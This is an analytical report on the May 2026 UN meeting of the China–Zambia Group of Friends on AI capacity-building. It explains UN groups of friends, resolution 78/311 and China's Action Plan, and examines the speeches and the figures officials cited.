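# The China–Zambia meeting on AI capacity-building at the United Nations, May 2026

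## What are AI capacity-building and a UN group of friends?

On 5 May 2026, China, Zambia and the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) held a meeting at United Nations headquarters in New York on how developing countries can gain the means to build and use artificial intelligence. The meeting was a session of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, an informal group of countries that China and Zambia have co-chaired since December 2024.

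Most of the terms in that description have a particular meaning at the UN, and some of them sound weightier than they are.

### AI capacity-building

Capacity-building is an old term in development aid for help that leaves a country able to do something for itself. AI capacity-building means helping a country gain the skills, institutions, data, computing power and models it needs to use, adapt and govern AI.

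Suppose a health ministry wants a diagnostic tool for its rural clinics. A nurse would describe a patient's symptoms aloud in the local language, and the software would list the likely illnesses and flag the cases that need hospital care. If few people speak the language, the ministry may find that no company sells such a tool and have to put one together itself.

It needs recordings and written text in the language, and patient records from its own clinics, because illnesses and the words people use for them vary from place to place. Someone has to collect, clean and label this data, with the patients' consent.

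It also needs a model. Training one from scratch is beyond the means of almost any health ministry, so a ministry would realistically have to take a model that already handles language and medicine in general and train it further on the local material. This is much easier with an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its weights, or parameters, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its output. Anyone can then download the model, run it and alter it. With a closed model, the ministry would send its requests over the internet to the developer's computers, and the developer would control the price, the access and any changes. Chinese officials usually call open-weight models "open-source", but in stricter usage an open-source model also comes with its training code and enough information about its data for others to rebuild it.

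Even a model that is free to download needs compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. The amount needed varies enormously. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a single good graphics card. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes, which would fill 25 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each before processing any questions. The clinics need steady power and either a connection to the machines running the model or a version of the tool small enough to run on a local device.

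The ministry also needs engineers who can adapt the model and keep it working, doctors who can test it against real cases, and nurses who know when to distrust it. It needs institutions too: a regulator that can judge whether the tool is safe, a law on patient records, a purchasing office that can understand a contract with a foreign supplier, and a budget that outlasts the pilot project. In its summary of another event around the same UN forum, the United Nations University (2026) similarly said that governments need stronger institutional and technical capacities as well as responsible regulation.

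Sources differ on what AI capacity-building includes, and the differences determine what a donor pays for. The AI Ethics and Governance Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Capacity Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (2024), a commentary on the Chinese government's plan of that name, divides the subject into infrastructure, industry, talent, public literacy, data and safety, and treats hardware and software infrastructure as the foundation that many poorer countries lack. *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (2026), delivered at the 5 May meeting, lists "computing power, data, and talent". Zambia's ambassador emphasised people and organisations, calling for investment in local engineers, technicians and institutions, according to the Permanent Mission of Zambia to the UN's *Zambia Reaffirms Commitment to Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at UN Event*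 (2026). These positions are compatible, but capacity-building can mean help as different as a shipment of chips and a ten-year programme to train engineers.

AI capacity-building is meant to address the AI divide, the gap between countries in their ability to build, use and shape AI. A country can have one of these abilities without the others. If its citizens consult a foreign chatbot every day, it uses AI, but it may build none and have no say in the rules and technical standards that govern it. If its health ministry bought a finished AI tool from abroad, that would narrow the gap in use but not the gap in building. Speakers at the UN mostly discuss the divide as a problem of the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific.

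### How a group of friends works

A group of friends is an informal, voluntary set of UN member states that promotes one subject. Such groups began in peacemaking. In the early 1990s, when the UN was trying to mediate an end to El Salvador's civil war, Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar enlisted Colombia, Mexico, Spain and Venezuela, which had an interest in the conflict but were not part of the great-power rivalry. Their backing gave the UN more leverage over the warring sides, who signed a peace agreement in January 1992. Similar groups soon formed around Haiti, Georgia, Guatemala and Tajikistan. In a 2010 handbook for mediators from the United States Institute of Peace, Teresa Whitfield described such groups as informal mini-coalitions.

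Since then, groups of friends have formed around almost any cause. The Universal Rights Group's *What are friends for*, an essay from about 2019 that tells this history, ends with a list of 43 groups active in New York, which it acknowledges is incomplete. Their subjects range from drowning prevention to Western Sahara. The early groups helped the Secretary-General to mediate, while today's groups hold events, issue joint statements and lobby other governments for resolutions. The great powers have also come to accept and use these groups, which were originally meant to bypass them. China, one of the five permanent members of the Security Council, co-chairs the AI group. In December 2025 it also launched a Group of Friends of Global Governance with nearly 40 founding members, according to Kabar's *Group of Friends of Global Governance established at UN headquarters* (2025).

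Each group decides who may join, as there is no general rule. Some are open to everyone. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Group of Friends of Victims of Terrorism* describes a group, led by Spain and Iraq, that any UN member or observer may join, including international organisations, and lists all its members. The Group of Friends of Mediation, which Finland and Türkiye co-chair, includes 53 member states, the UN itself, and several regional and other international organisations, according to UN Peacemaker's *Group of Friends*. Zhang (2024), in *International community urged to build partnerships for 'brighter, smarter future'*, reported for China Daily that more than 80 other countries, including the United States, sent representatives to the AI group's first meeting. Attending did not make these countries members or commit them to anything.

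The chairs do most of a group's work. They call meetings, set the agenda, look for new participants and try to find money for projects. Fu described a similar role on 5 May, when he promised that China and Zambia would seek ideas from member states and mobilise more resources. Some groups have outside help. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, a research and advocacy organisation, is the secretariat for the group that works on preventing genocide and other mass atrocities. On its page *Group of Friends of the Responsibility to Protect*, the Centre describes the group as an "informal inter-governmental platform".

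In New York, the chair is usually a permanent representative, the diplomat who heads a country's permanent mission, or standing office, at the UN. Permanent representatives normally hold the rank of ambassador. Fu Cong is China's permanent representative and Chola Milambo is Zambia's.

A group of friends, which UN members join voluntarily, cannot bind states. The UN Charter, the treaty that created the organisation, does not mention such groups or give them any powers. Even the General Assembly, where all 193 members sit, can impose decisions on governments only on a few matters internal to the UN. Members of a group could sign a treaty with one another, but their obligations would come from the treaty rather than the group.

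The Assembly approves the UN's budget and sets each country's share of it, and a group of friends has no role in that procedure. Its chairs can spend their own governments' funds, ask other countries for contributions, or find a UN body willing to co-host an activity under that body's mandate. The resources Fu spoke of mobilising are therefore voluntary. If the health ministry sends two officials to a workshop in China, whoever pays for it does so by choice and can stop the following year.

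A group can start without a vote, a treaty or a budget line, which is convenient but also makes groups easy to neglect. The Universal Rights Group found that they tend to dissolve or stagnate, though it inferred this from news of their meetings tapering off. It saw more promise in groups with a narrow task and an end date, such as one that worked on UN reform from 2004 to 2005. The AI group fits that advice poorly. UN Web TV's *The first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation* gives its aims as helping member states to use the platform and to carry out existing plans for AI capacity-building, which is a broad task with no deadline.

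### How a General Assembly resolution differs

The AI group exists to follow up General Assembly resolution 78/311 of July 2024, which China sponsored. Such a resolution does not bind states either, but it is more substantial than anything a group of friends can produce.

One or more governments write a draft resolution. Diplomats then negotiate it in informal consultations, often line by line, until they have wording that most or all of them can accept. The Assembly adopts the result either by a vote, in which each country has one vote and a simple majority is enough for most subjects, or by consensus, meaning that no country objects. Most resolutions pass by consensus, according to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*. Resolution 78/311 was also adopted by consensus.

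The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *General Assembly* lists the decisions that bind member states: approving the regular budget, electing members of the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council, and admitting, suspending or expelling countries. Everything else is a recommendation. States often prefer consensus because it gives a recommendation more authority. But consensus shows only that no government thought the text worth opposing in public, and a government can stay silent about a text it does not intend to act on.

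A resolution gives diplomats agreed wording that they can quote to one another for years. According to the UN Non-Governmental Liaison Service's *Negotiations and Decision Making at the United Nations* (2003), a guide for outside organisations, the Assembly's decisions also set policies and programmes for the UN Secretariat, the organisation's own staff. A resolution can therefore put UN officials to work on a subject even though it cannot compel governments. A group of friends cannot establish agreed wording or assign work to UN officials by itself. It can only persuade enough countries to bring a text to the Assembly.

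The health ministry can cite the resolution when it asks for help, but no country is legally required to grant the request.

### The STI Forum and its side events

The China Association for Science and Technology's own report, *Special Meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation* (2026), presents the 5 May event as a meeting of the group, and the United Nations' *Side Events Programme* (2026) lists it as a side event of the STI Forum, titled "AI Empowering Engineering Capacity Building".

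The STI Forum is the UN's yearly forum on science, technology and innovation for the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 goals on health, energy, cities and other areas that member states set in 2015 for 2030. Government officials, scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs attend. The president of the Economic and Social Council, the UN's main body for development questions, convenes the forum and appoints two co-chairs. The 2026 co-chairs were the ambassadors of Austria and Zambia, so Milambo was co-chairing both the forum and the group of friends. The eleventh forum ran on 6 and 7 May, and the meeting on AI took place the day before it opened.

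A side event is a session that governments, UN bodies or other organisations hold around a conference but outside its official proceedings. The United Nations' *Guidelines for Side Event Proposals* (2026) limit each session to 75 minutes and require the organisers to pay all the costs, invite the speakers and do their own publicity. Events at headquarters must be in English, without the interpretation provided at official UN meetings. The Secretariat and the forum's co-chairs choose among the proposals together, so in 2026 Zambia's ambassador had a role in selecting events while his own mission was co-organising one.

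Organisers compete for rooms, but a place in the programme is not rare. The United Nations counted 16 side events inside headquarters in 2026, 38 online and 11 elsewhere. It also said that it was not responsible for their content and that a listing did not imply endorsement.

A side event is not a negotiation either. Its organisers write their own summary, of at most one page, and must submit it to the Secretariat. The same three organisers, the Permanent Missions of China and Zambia to the UN and CAST, also held a side event at the 2025 forum. Their summary, *From Divide to Synergy* (2025), recommends more "practical exchanges and cooperation" on AI capacity-building. Governments did not have to agree to that recommendation and are not required to act on it.

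### CAST

CAST, the third organiser alongside the two governments, is China's national body of scientific societies and has 210 of them as members. It runs academic exchanges, popularises science and represents Chinese scientists and engineers in international federations, including the World Federation of Engineering Organizations. Since 2004 it has had consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council, which lets non-governmental organisations attend and contribute to some UN meetings, but not vote. This status also entitles CAST to propose side events.

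The China Association for Science and Technology's *About Us* describes the association as "non-governmental" but also, in the same sentence, as a bridge between the Communist Party, the government and the country's scientists. In a budget document published in translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the China Association for Science and Technology (2022) calls itself "a people's organization under the leadership of the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. The first duty it lists is to guide scientific workers in studying Xi Jinping's political thought, and the Chinese government funds it. Two of the three organisers of the 5 May meeting therefore answered to the same leadership in Beijing, though this does not make the engineers and scientists the association brings to New York any less expert.

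## What happened at the United Nations on 5 May 2026?

The United Nations programme lists the meeting in Conference Room 11 at UN headquarters from 10:00 to 11:15 that Tuesday. Two other side events began at the same time, one on science and multilateral cooperation and the other on farm technology. The meeting's theme was "AI Empowering Engineering Capacity Building", and the organisers promised practical projects that used AI to train and equip engineers.

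The UN Web TV recording for *AI Empowering Engineering Capacity-Building* lasts 2 hours and 28 minutes, about twice the scheduled time. Either the meeting overran or the camera was on before and after it. A UN transcript page has an identical summary, so it belongs to this meeting rather than to one of the group's earlier sessions.

More than 120 people from over 50 countries and international organisations attended, according to the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST). The second figure counts countries and organisations together, so fewer than 50 governments may have been present. CAST's *UN Hosts Meeting on AI Capacity-Building Cooperation, Co-sponsored by China and Zambia* (2025) reports that the same organisers' event a year earlier drew over 100 people from more than 70 countries and organisations. The 2026 meeting therefore drew slightly more people, but from fewer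 countries and organisations.

The Chinese and Zambian ambassadors, Fu Cong and Chola Milambo, co-chaired the meeting. China also sent Chen Jiachang, its vice-minister of science and technology, and Luo Hui, a senior member of CAST's Party leadership group. Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, represented the UN. Three Chinese scientists gave talks, bringing the Chinese total to six of the eight speakers named in CAST's account. Delegates from other countries also spoke, but CAST did not identify them.

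### What the two chairs asked for

Fu first asked countries to work together on "AI+", a Chinese policy term for adding AI to existing industries and services, in public well-being, technology, industry, culture and the training of skilled people. He then urged members to use the group for practical cooperation and to promote accessible open-source AI. Finally, he wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance and asked the group to support its new Scientific Panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, so that countries of the Global South could take part effectively.

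Few governments would object to any of this, partly because Fu attached no sums or targets to it. He named several Chinese initiatives, including an action plan on capacity-building and another on AI governance, and said that China wanted to carry them out. The only commitment he gave a date for was a workshop in Zhejiang province at the end of May. Fu also credited the group with two years of work, which CAST reported as "over two years", although the group was only 17 months old.

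Milambo spoke as a representative of the countries that are supposed to benefit. "Capacity building is not a transfer, it is a partnership," the ambassador said, as Zhang (2026) reported for China Daily in *China calls for stronger cooperation over AI*. Milambo also said that the question for Zambia and its partners was no longer whether to engage with AI, but how to do so fairly and in line with their own development priorities.

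In a transfer, the donor decides what to give, so a health ministry that wants a diagnostic tool for its clinics might receive a two-week course on chatbots when it needs people to record and label speech in a local language. In a partnership, the ministry would first describe its problem, and the two sides would then work out what each could contribute. Milambo's call for investment in local engineers and institutions, which the Permanent Mission of Zambia to the UN put at the centre of its press statement, follows from the same idea. A ministry with its own engineers can judge a foreign offer, repair what it accepts and change suppliers later.

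Milambo warned that gaps in computing power, data and financing could widen the distance between rich and poor economies. Fu also listed computing power and data, but named talent instead of financing. He promised to look for more resources, so the omission is not evidence of a disagreement. But China was vaguest about financing, which poorer countries are least able to supply for themselves.

### Gill, CAST and the scientists

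Gill called for international cooperation on AI to rest on policy, science and capacity-building. Policy and science roughly match the work of the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel, which the UN had already set up. If Gill had these two projects in mind, the proposal would give capacity-building the same standing.

Luo wanted the group to move from agreeing on a general framework to detailed work in particular fields. Chen made a similar appeal, according to Zambia's mission, and cited AI tutoring in secondary schools and AI diagnostic tools as everyday uses.

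The scientists' talks were the closest in the programme to its engineering theme. Guo Huadong and Wang Jian, both members of China's national academies, spoke alongside Song Haitao, who heads the school of artificial intelligence at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. All three advise CAST on its work with the UN. They spoke about international cooperation on AI in engineering, disaster prevention and deep-space computing, and presented Chinese projects meant to benefit the Global South. Disaster prevention is clearly useful in countries that suffer floods and droughts, but it is harder to see what deep-space computing offers a government short of engineers and electricity. CAST published no details of either talk.

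### Chen's three figures

Chen also said that China accounts for about 60 percent of the world's AI patents, and that its open-source AI communities have 170,000 models and serve 20 million developers. All three figures resemble ones that Chinese officials or companies had already published. They are evidence of how much AI activity there is in China, but they provide little information about what other countries receive from it.

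The patent figure had appeared six days earlier in a report from China's National Data Administration, according to Xinhua's *Report shows China leads in AI patents, digital economy booms* (2026). Global Times' *China becomes world’s top holder of AI patents* (2025) reported that the head of China's patent office gave the same share in April 2025 and credited it to the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency. Either the share barely changed in a year or officials were repeating an old estimate.

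Other counts show China even further ahead. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, a news article on Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, reports that China accounted for 74.2 percent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and the United States for 12.1 percent. Chen's figure may differ partly because it counts all existing patents rather than those granted in a single year.

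It is also difficult to decide which patents are about AI. Stanford SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents* summarises a 2026 working paper in which Hanming Fang and colleagues tested the US patent office's method of identifying them. The method caught fewer than 40 percent of AI patents, and nearly 60 percent of those it flagged were about something else. Using a more accurate method, the researchers counted 183,302 Chinese grants in 2023 and 48,197 American ones. The AI Index lists 97,990 Chinese grants for 2024, little more than half as many. China's lead is therefore well established, but its exact share depends heavily on the method.

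Patent counts also don't measure how much each patent matters. American patents receive more than half of all citations from later AI patents, according to CIW. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a chapter of the AI Index, credits the United States with 59 notable models in 2025 and China with 35. Fang and colleagues found that in both countries, a company's share price rose more on the day it received an AI patent than on the day it received another kind. This is evidence against sceptics' suspicion that subsidies and official targets have filled China's total with worthless patents.

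The patent figure had little practical meaning for most of the delegations in the room. A patent entitles its owner to stop others from using an invention, but only where an authority has granted it. A patent held only in China does not give a Zambian hospital a tool or stop the hospital from building one.

Chen's other two figures probably describe ModelScope, a website backed by the Chinese company Alibaba where developers share AI models. In April, Dou (2026) reported in the People's Daily article *Hangzhou emerges as a hub for open-source AI innovation* that ModelScope hosted more than 170,000 models and served over 25 million developers. In January, the Hangzhou government's *From open-source debate to on-the-ground practice* (2026) had reported more than 140,000 models and over 20 million users. Chen seems to have combined the April figure for models with the January figure for users.

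In Zhang's version of the speech, the communities had "developed" these models, but Global Times' *China calls for preventing AI from becoming ‘a game’* (2026), which relied on the state broadcaster China Media Group, reported that the open-source community had "gathered" them. "Gathered" is more accurate, because the collection includes models from foreign companies such as Mistral of France, according to GMT8 Press' *The Magic Community has seen a user growth of nearly ten million* (2026), a brief report based on information from Alibaba. Both versions also describe the models as multimodal, which normally means that a model handles several kinds of data, such as text and images. ModelScope as a whole covers text, images and video, but a text-only chatbot on the site is not multimodal.

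ModelScope's count of 170,000 models includes adapted copies of existing ones, so the number of independent systems is smaller. Alibaba has released more than 460 models in its Qwen family, and others have made over 300,000 derivatives of them, according to Fortune (2026). Counting adapted copies as new models helps explain how ModelScope grew from 70,000 models to 170,000 in nine months.

The number of developers is just as imprecise. The Shanghai government's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025) uses "user base" and "developers" for the same 16 million people, and the World Internet Conference published a ModelScope report that calls the later 25 million "users". Someone who opens an account may never build anything, and the totals don't distinguish users in Hangzhou from users in Lusaka.

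Downloads come closer to measuring use, although one person can download a model many times. Dou put ModelScope's total at more than 100 million. Fortune reported that Google's open models alone had 418 million downloads in 2026, citing figures from Hugging Face, an American site similar to ModelScope. The health ministry could not learn from even a reliable download figure whether any of these models works in its patients' language.

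### The "game" remark

According to the official text of the speech, Fu said that AI must not become "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy". Zhang quoted the same sentence in China Daily with a different ending, "the preserve of rich countries or wealthy elites". Either Fu departed from the prepared speech or an editor revised the English. The Global Times ran a headline based on the line, in which China warned against AI becoming "a game" for "a few wealthy countries".

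Fu's official wording covers rich people as well as rich countries, so it could apply to inequality within Zambia or within China. The Global Times headline left out rich people and added "a few", which turned the remark into a complaint about a handful of states. *AI development cannot be a game of rich countries*, a 2024 Global Times editorial, used almost the same words and accused "certain Western countries" of trying to suppress Chinese AI through export controls. Fu did not mention export controls or criticise any country by name.

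The phrase comes from Xi Jinping, who used it at the G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024. The Global Times editorial, published within days of the summit, quoted the phrase without naming Xi. Chinese diplomats then took up the phrase, and it was a standard line by the time Fu spoke. Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI, repeated it at a training workshop in October 2025, according to the ministry's *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (2025).

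A second Chinese diplomat used it in New York on the same day, so the two events are easy to confuse. Sun Lei, Fu's deputy, spoke at the AI for Good Lab, an exhibition of how UN bodies use AI. The exhibition had a separate slot, from 13:15 to 15:00 at 3 UN Plaza. The United Nations programme lists the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and China's mission among its organisers, but not Zambia or CAST.

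Sun said that AI should remain under human control and become an international public good, and offered China's support for using it within the UN system, according to Xinhua's *Chinese envoy calls for promoting AI for greater good* (2026). The report ends with Sun's version of the line, that AI "must not become a game only for the rich countries and the wealthy". Xinhua's separate story on Fu, *China calls for equitable sharing of AI-driven digital dividends* (2026), omits the remark, so anyone who followed the day through Xinhua alone would have credited it to Sun.

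The line fits how China usually talks about AI at the UN. *Framing AI at the UN* (2026), a policy brief from the University of Lodz in Poland, found that China presents AI as a "development equaliser" between richer and poorer countries. That position is awkward for China, which may count itself as a developing country but is far ahead of most others in AI and already belongs to the small group Fu was warning about. China Daily's own report on the meeting cited Stanford's finding that leading Chinese and American systems now perform about equally well, while computing power, data and talent are still held by a few.

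### What the meeting agreed, and who reported it

The published accounts mention no pledge of money, no joint statement and no timetable beyond the workshop in Zhejiang. Fu's mission, Zambia's mission and CAST all publicised the event and had good reason to announce any pledge, so the lack of any such announcement is fairly good evidence that nobody made one. According to CAST, the national delegates wanted to establish further "cooperative frameworks" and take practical measures, but the accounts don't record anyone offering to do this.

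The forum's official record contains little about the meeting. The United Nations' *Multi-stakeholder Forum on Science, Technology and Innovation for the Sustainable Development Goals* (2026), the summary by Milambo and the forum's other co-chair, has two paragraphs on the side events, but none of the events is named in those paragraphs.

The workshop went ahead. The United Nations' *Opening Remarks at Capacity Building Workshop* thanks the Chinese government, Zhejiang province and Zhejiang University for supporting it. Fu's text had promised one workshop, to be held in China, on AI in Africa and the Asia-Pacific. China Daily misreported this, writing that Fu announced regional workshops in Africa and the Asia-Pacific.

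Most of the news coverage came from Chinese state and Communist Party media: Xinhua, China Daily, Global Times and China Media Group. China's patent office reposted China Daily's *China Calls for Stronger Intl Cooperation on AI* (2026), including its patent figure. Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026) reproduces a Chinese social media account's report, which closely resembles CAST's. Global Times sought outside comment from Ma Jihua, a Chinese technology analyst. He praised China's open models, and had praised its patents in the same newspaper a year earlier.

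Two African outlets covered the meeting, but their articles closely follow the Zambian mission's press statement. iAfrica dated Milambo's speech to 6 May, the day the mission issued the statement. Efficacy News' *Zambia Calls for Fair and Inclusive Global AI Development at UN Forum* mistakenly described CAST as a co-chair of the group.

The reliance on official sources matters most for reports of what the other delegations said. CAST reported that they spoke highly of the group and of China's scientific community, but CAST was relaying praise it had itself received. Zhang added that participants from developing countries feared that unequal access to infrastructure and expertise would deepen existing divides. Neither account names any of these speakers or their countries.

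## How did the group begin, and what has it done?

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, proposed by the United States, in March 2024. In July it adopted another, proposed by China, and the Group of Friends grew out of that resolution.

### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The American text, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), passed without a vote on 21 March. A draft from ten days earlier lists 55 sponsors, including Zambia but not China. China was later among the 123 co-sponsors, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. Zambia's early sponsorship suggests that China did not prompt its interest in the subject.

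Much of the March resolution is about safety. It encourages governments to support the testing of AI systems before release, ways for users to report faults, protection of personal data, and labels such as watermarks that identify AI-generated content. One clause calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. The resolution also covers the AI divide and asks for financing, technical assistance and technology transfer for developing countries, so capacity-building was already on the Assembly's agenda when China put forward its own text.

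The Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, on 1 July 2024. It had 143 sponsors, including the United States. Fu told reporters that the two resolutions were complementary and that the American one was "more general", and thanked the United States for its positive role. The United States was more supportive of UN work on AI then than it later became.

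### What resolution 78/311 asks for

The resolution applies only to non-military AI. Most of its 15 numbered paragraphs encourage or call on governments, companies or UN bodies to act. UN diplomats generally treat "calls upon" as stronger than "encourages".

The resolution only encourages the international community to increase financing and technical assistance to developing countries, including through voluntary initiatives. It sets no amount or deadline and creates no fund. It also asks the Secretary-General to report, within existing resources, on the particular challenges that developing countries face in AI capacity-building.

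The resolution likewise only encourages technology transfer, and "on mutually agreed terms", a standard UN phrase meaning that whoever owns a technology has to consent to sharing it and can set a price. A health ministry could not use the resolution to demand a company's diagnostic model. The same paragraph of the resolution lists less contentious kinds of help, such as research cooperation, joint laboratories, training courses and workshops. It asks developed countries and "developing countries in a position to do so" to provide them, which allows China to act as a donor without giving up its status as a developing country.

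Resolution 78/311 mentions human rights several times. It says governments should develop and use AI with full respect for human rights, and a separate paragraph states that human rights and fundamental freedoms must be respected. The American resolution from March is more specific. It includes a clause on abandoning systems that break human rights law, which Resolution 78/311 lacks. Resolution 78/311 also does not mention privacy, so if the ministry wanted guidance on its patients' records, it would have to consult the American resolution.

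The most contentious paragraph calls on the international community to provide "a fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. On the day of the vote, Fu applied this general wording to a rule the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. Fu called on Washington to drop the rule and said that such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment, ABC News reported.

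The United States had supported the wording and evidently did not think it outlawed the Treasury's rule. It had some basis for this. The paragraph does not mention investment or export controls, and it covers only "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, so a government that restricts trade on security grounds can argue that the systems in question are not trustworthy. China could quote the clause against American restrictions, but the clause did not settle whether they were legitimate.

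On two other points, China's later statements go further than the resolution. Fu said in 2024 that China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI, and repeated in May 2026 that the UN should have that role. The resolution supports a central UN role in the narrower field of "international development cooperation". Fu also urged the group in 2026 to promote open-source AI, while the resolution asks governments to consider its risks as well as its benefits.

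The resolution asks the UN system to strengthen cooperation through "voluntary and transparent" frameworks or initiatives, but it does not create a group of friends or ask anyone to create one. The group is voluntary but may not be transparent.

### China's Action Plan

China and Zambia hosted a high-level meeting on AI capacity-building in New York on 25 September 2024, during the Assembly's annual debate. Serbia's president and the UN's deputy secretary-general attended, along with ministers from Indonesia and Zambia. The newsletter Geopolitechs reported that representatives came from over 80 countries and international organisations.

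Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, announced the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All at the meeting. The plan has ten actions in five areas, according to the text of the speech, *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (2024).

China offered to work with other countries on AI and digital networks that can operate together. Under the heading "AI Plus", which Fu later called "AI+", it offered to cooperate on developing and applying models, on an international platform for capacity-building, and on open-source communities. It promised short and medium-term training programmes for developing countries. It also offered to help build language resources and data infrastructure, and to share its policies and techniques for testing, certifying and regulating AI.

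The offer on language resources could matter a lot to the health ministry. But Wang said only that China was "ready to work with" other countries on it, and used similar wording for most of the plan. A country that wanted recordings of its languages, or a data centre, would still have to negotiate the project and find out who would pay.

The speech's only promise with both a number and a date was that China would hold ten AI workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. The Foreign Ministry's numbered series of AI capacity-building workshops had reached only its third by then, but China may well have met the target by counting courses that other Chinese institutions ran.

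China published a progress report on the plan in October 2026, at a forum in Xiongan, a new city near Beijing. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said at a press briefing that the report covered two years of results, experience and examples (卢, 2026, *外交部：欢迎更多国家探讨人工智能能力建设合作路径*). The report describes access to technology as the starting point and independent development as the goal. Guo similarly said that every country has a right to the "foundational capabilities" for developing AI independently (People's Daily Online, 2026, *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation*). Neither account of the briefing gives the number of workshops.

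Wang ended the 2024 speech by proposing a group of friends to help carry out both the resolution and the plan. From the start, the group has therefore been meant both to follow up a text that the whole Assembly adopted and to promote a programme that is China's alone. UN Web TV lists the resolution and the plan among the reasons for the group's first meeting, along with the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN members had adopted that September.

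### The group's meetings

The group first met on 3 December 2024. The countries attending included the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Brazil, Egypt and Ethiopia, according to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*. Fu called for equal opportunities to develop AI, and for "robust security guardrails" and human control.

Accounts differ on who spoke for Zambia. China Daily named Emmanuel Pamu, a permanent secretary at the Ministry of Finance and National Planning, while Lingua Sinica's *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends* named Prudence Kaoma, an acting permanent secretary at the same ministry. Either way, Zambia sent a finance and planning official, although its technology minister had attended the high-level meeting in September.

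In April 2025 the two chairs sent a questionnaire to UN members and international organisations, asking what they expected from the group. The following month, in *Opening Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (2025), Fu said that it had brought in a lot of feedback, but he did not give any of the answers. He said only that, based on the feedback, China would hold regular activities for policy exchanges, knowledge sharing and practical cooperation, aims broad enough to fit almost any set of replies.

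That speech opened the group's side event at the 2025 STI Forum, on 6 May. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain and the deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union also spoke, so China dominated the list of named speakers less than it would a year later. Two Chinese engineers presented examples of AI in use: Gong Ke, a former president of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations, and Liu He, of a petroleum research institute. According to CAST and the Permanent Missions of China and Zambia to the UN, the discussion covered AI for engineering in Africa, the modernisation of traditional industries, and open-source AI. Engineering became the theme of the 2026 meeting.

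| Date | Event | Theme | Reported attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2024 | High-level meeting hosted by China and Zambia, before the group existed | International cooperation on AI capacity-building | Over 80 countries and organisations (Geopolitechs) |
| 3 December 2024 | The group's first meeting | Launch of the group | More than 80 countries besides the hosts (China Daily) |
| 6 May 2025 | Side event at the STI Forum | "From Divide to Synergy" | Over 100 people from more than 70 countries and organisations (China Association for Science and Technology) |
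| 5 May 2026 | Side event at the STI Forum | "AI Empowering Engineering Capacity Building" | More than 120 people (Fudan University), from over 50 countries and organisations |

The figures in the last column count different things, so they do not necessarily show a steady decline from over 80 to over 70 to over 50. China Daily's figure for the launch covers only countries, while the 2026 figure includes organisations. The 2025 figure is ambiguous because another article on CAST's website, *AI capacity-building event hosted by China and Zambia at UN*, gives more than 70 countries and mentions the organisations separately.

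Fewer governments probably came in 2026 than to either of the earlier meetings, since the 2026 total is the smallest of the three even with organisations included. This is weak evidence of waning interest. The first meeting was a launch, which attracts governments that want to find out what is being launched, while the later meetings were side events competing with others for the same delegates. More people attended in 2026 than in 2025, and all the figures are rounded numbers from the organisers or Chinese media.

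Neither chair seems to have published a membership list. So if a country sent a diplomat in 2024 but has sent nobody since, it is hard to tell whether it has left the group, or whether it ever joined.

Fu said in May 2026 that the group had convened four open meetings. Three are presumably those of December 2024, May 2025 and May 2026. The fourth could be a meeting that attracted no publicity, or Fu may have included the high-level meeting of September 2024, which China and Zambia also hosted. The second explanation would fit Fu's count of workshops, which also includes one that predates the group.

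Fu seems to have treated everything China had done since the resolution as the group's work. That would also help explain why Fu said the group was two years old when it was 17 months old. The resolution was 22 months old by then, which rounds to two years.

### The three workshops behind "nearly 200"

Fu also said that the group had organised three AI capacity-building workshops in China, which brought together nearly 200 representatives of member states. These are almost certainly the first three workshops in the Foreign Ministry's numbered series.

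The series began with a workshop in Shanghai in early September 2024, three months before the group's launch. The UN and the Chinese government hosted it together, and Wang said nearly 40 countries took part. António Guterres, then on an official visit to China, told the participants that AI capacity was concentrated in "a handful of powerful companies" and even fewer countries, according to UN Geneva's *Make AI work for everyone, UN chief says* (2024). He also pointed to an upcoming report from the UN's AI advisory body, which was expected to recommend a global fund and a network for developing AI capacity.

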